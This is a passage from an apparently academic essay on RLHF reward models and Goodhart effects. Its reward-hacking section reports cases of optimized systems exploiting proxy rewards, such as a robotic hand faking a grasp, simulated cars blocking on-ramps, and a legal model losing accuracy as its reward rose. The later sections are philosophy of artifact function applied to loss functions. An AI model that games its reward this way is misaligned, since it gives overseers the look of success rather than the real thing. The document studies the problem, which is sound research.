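The clearest evidence comes from developers who drop the penalty by setting β to zero when training reasoning models. Kruszewski and colleagues name several such groups, including the developers of Dr. GRPO. Dymetman reports their argument that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. With β at zero, all models that always answer correctly score equally, so there is no particular distribution to fit and only the reward description applies. Training still starts from the base model, but the drift from 60:40 to about 83:17 between two equally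 good answers suggests that this starting point is a poor substitute for the penalty in keeping the model close to the base.

Kruszewski and colleagues instead started by defining the filtered model as their target distribution, then looked for a way to approximate it. "Fitting" therefore describes their aim literally, even though the rewards came from the same kind of checker.

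## Learned reward models in place of human intentions

The tilted distribution is only as good as the rewards that define it. In RLHF, those rewards come from a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. These choices are only evidence of what would serve the developers' purpose for the language model.

### From comparisons to intentions

A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which DPO also assumes, turns the rewards of the two responses into the probability of each choice:

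P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A response has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred over another if its reward is higher by 1, and an 88% chance if its reward is higher by 2. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change them. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the log loss, which is the average of −log P over the raters' choices, where P is the probability the model assigned to each choice.

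This procedure stacks three substitutions on top of each other:

| Quantity | What it stands in for | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on recorded comparisons | Success in predicting raters' choices | Surrogate |
| Learned reward | What a given pool of raters would choose | Surrogate, if somebody specifies the pool and the question |
| What the raters would choose | What the developers intend | Proxy |

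The log loss here is the two-class logistic loss, with the difference in rewards as the score. It would be consistent for predicting the more popular response if the score could be any function of the two responses, but giving each response a single reward restricts the score. For example, if two thirds of raters choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A, the best-fitting rewards are all equal and predict none of the three majorities.

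Developers then use the learned reward to score responses that no rater has seen. They could define the target exactly, as the share of a fixed pool of raters who would choose one response over another, but asking the raters every time would cost too much. The learned reward is a surrogate for that target and a proxy for what the developers intend, which has no formula.

Raters' choices can differ from human intentions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Even a reward model that predicted every rater's choice perfectly would have rewarded this behavior.

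### Surrogate gaps and Goodhart gaps

A surrogate gap is the target performance that developers lose by optimizing a surrogate instead of a formally defined target. If the surrogate loss is consistent, the gap shrinks to zero as the surrogate risk approaches the lowest value any function could reach. A Goodhart gap is the difference between a proxy and the purpose behind it, and it widens as developers optimize the proxy harder.

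The gap between reward and true quality can widen even as quality improves. Suppose a response's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, with quality and error each following a standard normal distribution. Responses with a reward of 2 have an average quality of 1, and responses with a reward of 4 have an average quality of 2. Selecting for the higher reward doubles both the gap and the average quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

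### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how misleading learned rewards can be. Human comparisons are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

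They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For Best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks the best of n responses, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward, measured from the starting model's average, followed two curves:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the Best-of-N curve is d − 0.25d². Its slope is 1 − 0.5d, so the gold reward peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4:

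| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these constants, choosing the response with the highest learned reward from 24 million would do no better than keeping the first response generated. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

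Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold reward fell. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in quality to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the downturn, because under that assumption quality keeps rising with the reward.

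Methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, follow a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures how often GPT-4 judged a model's answers better than a reference. The reinforcement-learning curve fits these results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the highest gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected among up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold reward rose linearly with √(ln M), although for the smallest reward model a linear fit in ln M worked almost as well. Under the √(ln M) fit, doubling the largest dataset would add only about a tenth of the gain from increasing M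 from 600 to 300,000.

They also prove a limit for a simplified case with normally distributed rewards. If K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the gain over the base model is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Letting K grow faster than the logarithm of M therefore cannot raise this limit, and it gives the reward model's errors more room to do harm.

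The downturn still occurs in recent systems. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. They rated the results with a larger gold judge on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a score. One model peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. In another set of runs, however, weakening the penalty for diverging from the base model raised the peak from 357 to 1,122, so they could have optimized harder under the stronger penalty without losing gold reward.

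*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO became less accurate as its proxy reward rose. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward increased from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a comparison on 320 questions before and after training, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. After training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

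### Low error without low regret

Developers usually test a reward model on responses like those in its training data, but a low error there does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose a base model has 1,000 equally likely responses, half good, with a true reward of 1, and half bad, with a true reward of 0. A reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives one bad response a reward of 2. A policy that fully maximizes the reward model's score will always give that bad response and earn a true reward of 0.

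The mean squared error is 0.004, and the correlation between learned and true rewards is 0.99. But the policy that maximizes the learned reward always writes the one bad response. Its regret, the best possible true reward minus its own, is 1, the maximum. If that response were a thousand times rarer under the base model, the error would be about a thousand times smaller, but the regret would still be 1.

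The log loss has the same weakness because it is also an average over the data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Zhu and colleagues about rewards that are linear in a response's features. The theorem shows that the fitted reward converges to the true one as comparisons accumulate, but a policy trained on it can fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

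In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. When they optimized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

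They prove that staying close to the base policy limits the damage:

(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J̃(π) − J̃(π₀))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

J and J̃ are the average true and proxy rewards. Under the base policy π₀, the two rewards have standard deviations σ and σ̃ and correlation r. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average squared relative change in how often each action occurs in each situation. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true reward is certain to improve if the proxy rises by more than 0.44 standard deviations. For the policy that always writes the one bad response, χ² is 999 and the bound allows a loss of about one standard deviation, which is what that policy loses.

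Laidlaw and colleagues also tested RLHF, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. They used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which developers outside an experiment cannot do.

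### Heavy-tailed errors

How well a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true utility plus an error, and proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed and true utility is not, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards with almost no KL divergence from the base model while being no more useful than it.

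For example, suppose the reward model overrates one in a trillion of the base model's responses by at least a million. A policy that writes such responses once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average reward by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.00015, so any ordinary KL penalty would hardly affect it.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided utility has no upper bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

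Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards given by Starling 7B, an open reward model. Its rewards for 16,000 texts from a chatbot were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for sequences of tokens with extreme rewards. Making the highest-reward sequence 1% of the chatbot's output would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

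This makes the catastrophic case unlikely for that reward model, but Kwa and colleagues say that errors in practice are probably not independent of utility. If a reward model overrates long answers, for instance, its errors depend on length, which developers are unintentionally selecting for. This dependence could produce the downturn that Gao and colleagues found, even with light tails.

### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

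Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe no matter how anyone optimizes them. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when the true reward differs between them.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot follows fixed plans, because no plan earns more reward than another while cleaning fewer rooms. If only the attic earns a reward, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms.

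Even the safer reward fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0, even though it leaves more rooms clean on average. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if developers allow every small change to a policy's action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all as equal.

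More interesting unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on a straight line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state.

Language models sample their tokens at random, so the negative theorem is the more relevant one, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict. Cross-entropy would fail to meet it as a proxy for accuracy, since it ranks Model B above Model A in the ten-item example, while accuracy ranks Model A higher. Consistency limits how much such reversals can reduce accuracy when cross-entropy is near its lowest attainable value. No comparable theorem relates a learned reward to the developers' purpose.

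### Accurate reward models that train badly

A reward model can also rank every pair of responses correctly and still be bad for training. Suppose a language model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the difference in their logits is 0.25 times the difference in their rewards. With rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, the ranking is right, but the slope is one hundredth of what it would be with rewards of 0 and 1.

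Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards among the initial model's responses. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly.

One experiment tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a large reward model as the true reward. A second reward compressed the true reward's values without changing their order, so it still ranked every pair correctly. With all rewards on a common scale, the compressed reward had a variance of 0.11, while a learned reward model that correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs had a variance of 0.63. Training on the compressed reward increased the true reward more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models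 did.

In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. The learned reward helped at that stage for the same reason cross-entropy does: it had a larger slope than the target. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under a learned reward and sometimes fell. Best-of-N doesn't use slopes, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method.

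Raychev and colleagues also found that more accurate judges can train worse writers. At every size tested, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately produced the higher-rated story writer in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better writer than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

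Low variance is not an obvious explanation, because these judges only picked winners and gave no numerical rewards. The result may also depend on the gold judge, which itself answered immediately. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training and chose the immediate-answer version 42 times, close to an even split.

### Is overfitting Goodhart's law?

Gao and colleagues suggest that one can think of overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. In both cases, the target improves at first and may then get worse while the optimized quantity keeps improving. More data, penalties and early stopping can help with both. A widening gap between proxy and target does not show that the target lacks a formula. In Soudry and colleagues' image network, the validation loss more than doubled as the training error fell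 to zero, but the target was the expected loss on new images, which has a formula.

Inconsistent surrogates make the distinction even less clear. In the example with three mail folders, lowering the Crammer-Singer loss can raise the share of misfiled messages from 60% to 70%, even with unlimited data.

The over-optimization curves measure the gap between a proxy and the gold reward, not between a proxy and an intention. The gold reward is the output of a particular network, so the target in these experiments is formally defined. Nobody could draw the same curve for intentions without first choosing a number to represent them, so readers cannot tell from a curve's shape whether the proxy departs from an intention or from another formally defined quantity.

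The distinction still affects what developers can do about a gap. When the target has a formula, they can measure the gap on fresh cases and look for a method that provably closes it. More data from the same population reduces overfitting, and a consistent loss removes the Crammer-Singer problem. More comparisons bring a learned reward closer to the gold one, though slowly. When the target is what humans intend, however, more comparisons from the same raters only make a reward model better at predicting those raters' judgments, including their mistakes.

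Raychev and colleagues' stories show that even the gold judge can miss a problem. In one setting, 94% of the stories that a model wrote when its gold rating was highest during training began with the same line. The judge compared stories for the same prompt, so it could not detect that so many opened alike. Developers could add a penalty for repeated openings, but a low repetition score would be another proxy for the variety that readers want.

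## Theories of artifact function applied to loss functions

The function of a penalty for repeated openings would be to increase variety, even if it measured variety badly. Its formula doesn't determine that function, because someone could use the same formula to detect copied homework. Its optimum doesn't either, because a consistent loss can share an optimum with several targets. Philosophers of technology have a similar problem with ordinary objects. A laptop fan cools the computer and also hums, and they want to explain why its function is cooling and not humming.

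Theories of artifact function explain a thing's function by what people intend it to do, why people keep copying it, or what it contributes to a larger system. Some philosophers have applied these ideas to trained networks, but apparently none has applied them to loss functions. The conclusions about losses below are therefore extrapolations, and the theories' proponents might disagree with them.

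In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga lists several things a good theory should do. It should separate an artifact's functions from its side effects and allow for malfunction, so that a broken fan still has the function of cooling. An artifact's function should help explain why the artifact exists and has the structure it does. The theory should also allow new kinds of artifacts to have functions, as the first zipper did. Finally, it should allow for "phantom" functions, which an artifact has but can never perform, such as an amulet's function of protecting against the evil eye.

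### What people intend a loss to do

On an intentionalist theory, an artifact has the function of doing F if somebody designs, makes or uses it intending it to do F. *Artifact*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Karen Neander's version, in which a designer only has to choose the artifact for some effect and believe, or at least hope, that it will work. This theory can assign functions to both zippers and amulets.

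On this theory, cross-entropy has whatever function people choose it for. For an email provider that wants few misfiled messages, its function is to produce an accurate filter. For a hospital that needs risk estimates, it is to produce good probabilities. Many developers use next-token loss to prepare a model for further training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues meant PPO's clip to prevent excessively large updates so as to raise the return. The theory needs a way to decide which intended effect in such a chain is the function.

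The usual counterexample to theories that base function on intention is a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity although nobody in the group intends this. The sociologist Robert Merton called such effects latent functions. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2017 that training a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss slowly widens the margin between the classes. Engineers had used the loss for years without intending this effect. Widening the margin would be a good candidate for a latent function if it improved their classifiers and so helped to keep the loss popular.

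Intentions can also create functions too easily. Artiga points out that a person sitting in a living room can't turn the Eiffel Tower into a bird's nest just by deciding that this is its function, and so requires the person to have some control over the object. But engineers have full control over their losses, so this requirement doesn't stop an engineer's intentions from giving a loss a new function. An engineer might sort training messages by their cross-entropy to find mislabeled ones, which is a clever use of the loss but hardly what it is for.

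### Why people keep copying it

The etiological theory, which Ruth Millikan and others developed for biology, defines a thing's function by its history instead. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it. *Artifacts and Their Functions* (Eaton, 2020) extends this theory to artifacts. People whisk eggs and scrub pots with forks, but they keep making forks because forks spear food and carry it to the mouth, so that is a fork's function. An artifact's function need not be its most frequent use. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together.

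An artifact's function can also change over time. Edison saw the phonograph mainly as a machine for dictation and similar tasks, and resisted its use for music. But people wanted music, and manufacturers kept the modifications that served it. Next-token loss may have gone through a similar change. Developers of phone keyboards use it because they want good guesses at the next word, while chatbot developers copy it because the resulting models respond well to further training. If the second reason now explains most of the copying, the loss has acquired a new function without any change to its formula.

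Engineers copy cross-entropy largely by convention. *Problem Learning* (2021) notes that standard tasks usually come with standard losses, and that classification's is cross-entropy. Engineers may have kept to this convention because cross-entropy produces accurate classifiers, or because it trains stably, with a large slope wherever the network is confidently wrong. These explanations are hard to separate because stable training helps make the classifiers accurate.

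Eaton and Artiga would probably interpret the evidence differently. For Eaton, people copy an artifact when it meets their needs better than its competitors do. Hui and Belkin found that classifiers trained with squared loss were usually at least as accurate as those trained with cross-entropy, so greater accuracy may not be why cross-entropy became more common. Artiga requires only that people copy an artifact for its benefits, and says that an umbrella would have the same function if it were the only model on the market. On Artiga's view, both losses can have the function of producing accurate classifiers.

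The history of PPO's clip is less clear, since people may have copied it only because it came with code that worked. Engstrom and colleagues found that other details of that code also improved PPO's results. The clip probably helped engineers who wanted to take larger steps, but PPO's popularity is weak evidence about the clip's function.

New artifacts are the standard problem for the etiological theory. On a strict version of the theory, the linear-core losses that Mohri and Zhong published in 2026 have no function until people copy them for their success. Millikan's remedy is that a new artifact gets a "derived" function from the intention behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates derived functions with a chameleon, which may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has had before. The shade gets its function from the color-changing mechanism that produced it. Dai's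 training method is much like the chameleon. It draws a random loss for each training step and then replaces it, so an individual loss could only derive its function from that of the method.

### What it contributes to a larger system

In Robert Cummins's causal-role theory, an item has the function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to some capacity of a system that contains it, regardless of intentions or history. The functions this theory assigns to losses are easy to check against the code. Cross-entropy and next-token loss supply gradients to the optimizer, and PPO's clip removes the gradient for actions whose probabilities have already moved far enough. When engineers compute cross-entropy on held-out data, its function is instead to rank checkpoints.

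Saying that a loss function supplies gradients is accurate but not very informative, because almost every training loss does. One could instead treat the whole engineering project as the system and say that cross-entropy contributes to its capacity to produce accurate filters. But a loss also contributes to a network's capacity to memorize random labels, and nobody thinks that is its purpose.

Eaton borrows a counterexample from Larry Wright, in which a nut comes loose in an engine and happens to land where it adjusts a valve. The nut helps the engine run, but adjusting valves is not its function. The same problem could arise with the clip, whose upper limit made a language model's output less varied even when the rewards were random. If some application happened to need less varied output, reducing variety would be the clip's function under the causal-role theory. Malfunction is also hard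 to explain under this theory, because a part that contributes nothing has no function and so cannot fail to perform it.

### Use plans

Vermaas and Houkes set four requirements for theories of artifact function. In the list they later published in *Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas 2010), the first is to distinguish an artifact's lasting proper functions from passing ones, and the fourth is to give innovative artifacts the right functions. They argued that theories based on copying and not on intentions fail the fourth. Preston (2003) replied in *Of marigold beer* that theories based on intentions, including theirs, fail the first. Preston suspected that the requirements were inconsistent and recommended dropping the fourth, to preserve the social side of artifact function.

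The same conflict arises for losses. A theory that drops the first requirement can't explain why training classifiers is more central to cross-entropy than finding mislabeled messages. A theory that drops the fourth may imply that linear-core losses have no function, although Mohri and Zhong can explain exactly what these losses should do. The second problem seems worse in a field where researchers publish new losses all the time.

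Houkes and Vermaas (2023), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, argue that the intentional, causal-role and evolutionary accounts have complementary weaknesses, but that simply joining them doesn't remove the weaknesses. Their own combination is the ICE theory, named after intention, causal role and evolution. It starts from use plans, which are series of actions toward a goal, such as filling a coffee maker with water, adding the grounds and switching it on. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, state when a person is justified in ascribing the function of doing F to an item, relative to a use plan and an account of how things work:

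- I: The person believes that the item can do F, and that the plan reaches its goal partly for this reason.
- C: The account justifies both beliefs.
- E: The person has passed the plan and these beliefs on to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

One use plan for cross-entropy is to collect labeled messages, run gradient descent on the loss, keep the checkpoint with the fewest held-out errors and quarantine whatever scores above 0.5. The goal is an accurate filter, and the loss's function is to supply gradients that lead to one. A hospital that wanted risk estimates would choose the checkpoint differently and might rescale the scores afterwards. Houkes and Vermaas point out that aspirin is a painkiller in one use plan and a blood thinner in another, and cross-entropy can likewise have two functions.

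Condition C makes the function of PPO's clip depend on what an engineer knows. TRPO's lower bound doesn't strictly cover PPO, so the justification for saying what the clip does has to come mostly from experiments. An engineer who had read only the original comparison could reasonably say that the clip keeps training from failing, but one who had also read Engstrom and colleagues would have to add that a lower learning rate can have much of the same effect.

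Artiga observes that ICE is primarily a theory of when people may ascribe a function to a thing, which leaves open when the thing has one. Artiga also objects to ICE's demand that such ascriptions be justified, using the example of Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy so dilute that scientists see no way for it to work. When scientists complain that it can't treat disease, they assume that treating disease is its function.

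### Combining intention and copying

Artiga's dual-aspect theory keeps intention and copying but drops the demand for justification. An effect F is a paradigm case of an artifact's function if and only if

1. people have reproduced artifacts of that type at least partly because they did F, and
2. somebody with control over the artifact designs it, makes it or intends to use it to do F.

An effect that meets only one condition is a marginal function. Driving nails meets both conditions for a hammer. Protection from the evil eye meets only the second for an amulet, and strengthening group identity meets only the first for a totem pole. Blocking the wind meets neither for a rock that happens to do it.

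Artiga argues that somebody who intends to turn a screw with a coin gives it only a marginal function, and that its paradigmatic function is still to serve as money. This is a reply to the objection that the coin would become a screwdriver as soon as somebody had that intention. The engineer who uses cross-entropy to find mislabeled messages likewise gives it a marginal function.

| Theory | Cross-entropy in a spam filter | Next-token loss | PPO's clip |
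|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionalist | Producing an accurate filter | Preparing a model for further training | Preventing very large updates |
| Etiological | Producing accurate classifiers, training stably, or both | Probably preparing models for further training | Unclear, since people copied PPO as a whole |
| Causal-role | Supplying gradients | Supplying gradients | Removing some gradients |
| ICE | Supplying gradients that lead to an accurate filter | Supplying gradients that lead to a good base model | Preventing very large updates, as far as the evidence supports this |
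| Dual-aspect | Producing an accurate filter, probably as a paradigm case | Preparing a model for further training, probably as a paradigm case | Preventing very large updates, at least as a marginal case |

The clip is the hardest case. Its designers stated its purpose clearly, but its effect on PPO's success is uncertain.

### Side effects, malfunctions and phantom functions

An email provider that only sorts messages into folders has no use for calibrated probabilities, so they are not an intended effect of cross-entropy there. They could still be the reason people copied the loss. But Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that deep networks were badly overconfident, and engineers kept training them with cross-entropy. This suggests that calibration was not the main reason for copying it, although engineers could also correct the probabilities after training. At the hospital, good probabilities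 are an intended effect and therefore at least a marginal function, while at the email provider they may be only a side effect.

Whether overfitting counts as a malfunction also depends on the loss's function. In Soudry and colleagues' image network, the validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The loss was working if its function was to produce an accurate classifier, but failing if it was to produce good probabilities. It was also working if its only function was to supply gradients, since it still supplied them.

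A spam filter that memorizes its training messages and delivers all other mail is useless to its owners, but the fault may not lie in the loss. Artiga mentions that many warranties cover only damage from proper use. For Houkes and Vermaas, proper use means carrying out a socially established use plan. The usual plan for cross-entropy includes a check on held-out data, so an engineer who skips the check has arguably misused the loss.

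Phantom functions occur in training code too. Developers add the k₁ estimate of KL divergence to the loss to keep the model close to its base model, but Shah and colleagues showed that the term doesn't do this on average. On the intentionalist and dual-aspect theories, keeping the model close is still the term's function, even though the term can't perform it. On the causal-role theory the term has no such function, and on the ICE theory nobody who knew of that result could justify ascribing that function to it. Artiga's verdict seems the most useful, because a developer who discovered the problem would naturally say that the term wasn't doing its job.

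A surrogate may also be unable to reach its target on some data. Minimizing Bartlett and colleagues' kinked loss gives a score of zero to every message with a spam probability between 1/3 and 2/3. If a mailbox contained only such messages, the minimizer could not separate spam from legitimate mail, even if the loss's designer had hoped it would. But a loss that lacks a general guarantee need not have a phantom function. Minimizing a convex loss, for example, can still achieve the lowest adversarial error on some distributions.

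### Can a formula have a function?

Cross-entropy is a mathematical formula, so it can't wear out or physically move anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty with symphonies. Philosophers usually think abstract objects have no location or causal powers, so it is hard to see how a composer could create one. Amie Thomasson proposed a category of abstract artifacts, which people create but which have no location, and other philosophers have extended it to software. Philosophers still disagree about how anyone creates such a thing.

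We can avoid most of this by applying theories of function to copies. The US Mint makes quarters that resemble each other, and we can explain what quarters are for without deciding whether there is also an abstract quarter. Engineers likewise copy lines of code that compute cross-entropy, and those lines have effects when they run on a chip. The ICE definition mentions "physicochemical" capacities, which a running program has and a formula lacks. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes a related view of neural networks, treating them as mathematically defined systems that approximate the behavior of physical ones.

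Applying Houkes and Vermaas's account to loss functions still stretches it, since they initially set theories and models aside to concentrate on practical objects. But a loss in running code is more like a practical object, such as a tea bag, than a scientific theory, because people use it to get something done.

### A loss's function and the goal of training

Even if we agree on the function of a loss, we may not know the goal of training. In a plan for making coffee, the filter's function is to hold back the grounds, but the goal is a cup of coffee. Similarly, cross-entropy could have the function of supplying good gradients in a process whose goal is an accurate spam classifier.

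Writers on machine learning often don't distinguish between the loss as a statement of the goal and the loss as a tool for reaching it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes loss functions as an attractive way to specify the goals of artificial neural networks. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that the loss formalizes the learning goal, but also advises engineers to consider how much computing power a loss requires and how well the resulting model will handle new data. Computing power is a reason to prefer one tool to another, and it would be strange to count it as part of the goal. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) calls objective functions "mere proxies" for the true objective.

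*Subjective functions* (2025) distinguishes learning from other changes, such as wear and tear, by whether they improve performance as measured by an objective function. This definition could be used to argue that the loss must be the goal, but it doesn't specify which function to use. Soudry and colleagues' network was learning if we measure it by validation error, but not if we use validation loss.

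Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks whether a trained system has a goal of its own. Training keeps combinations of weights that have the right effects, so a trained network can have a function, just as a heart can. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has the function of classifying images. But Butlin denies that it has a goal, because it was trained only on how well each output matched the correct label, not on what the output might lead to. In his view, a system gets goals only from a learning process that is sensitive to how one output makes later success possible. DQN, which learned to play Atari games from their scores, meets this condition. Base language models don't, since their outputs during pretraining have no effect on their later inputs.

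By this reasoning, a walking robot trained with PPO has a goal that concerns the reward it collects over a whole run. It would be odd to say its goal is a high value of the clipped objective, because the code replaces that objective after every batch.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) says, by analogy with natural selection, that the function of a weight configuration depends on its role in minimizing the loss during training. It acknowledges the important difference that mutations are random while training adjusts the weights toward lower loss. But engineers also select among checkpoints, often by held-out accuracy. In those cases, the weights are released partly because they were accurate, so a selection-based theory should give them a function that comes from the engineers' choice as well as from the loss.

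### When designers, copiers and users disagree

Spencer Silver invented the weak adhesive used on Post-it notes while trying to make a very strong one. Artiga says that the users' intentions and the reasons for copying matter much more here than the inventor's plan. A loss can also involve several people, including the researcher who proposed it, the programmers who added it to a software library and the engineer who trains a model with it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) says it is far from obvious where an AI system's purpose comes from. It treats the designers' intentions as the simple answer, but also considers what promotes the system's own survival.

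For losses, many of these disagreements about function disappear once we specify whether we mean a type of loss or one training run. Engineers may copy cross-entropy because it produces accurate classifiers, while one hospital uses it to estimate risks. Both can be true, but the hospital's reason is more relevant to what its model is for.

A real conflict can still arise within one project. Suppose the hospital's engineer copies a standard training script that keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, and the resulting network is badly overconfident. The loss has worked as well as it does for everyone else who runs the script, but the engineer has followed a use plan for accurate classification when the hospital needed one for estimating risk.
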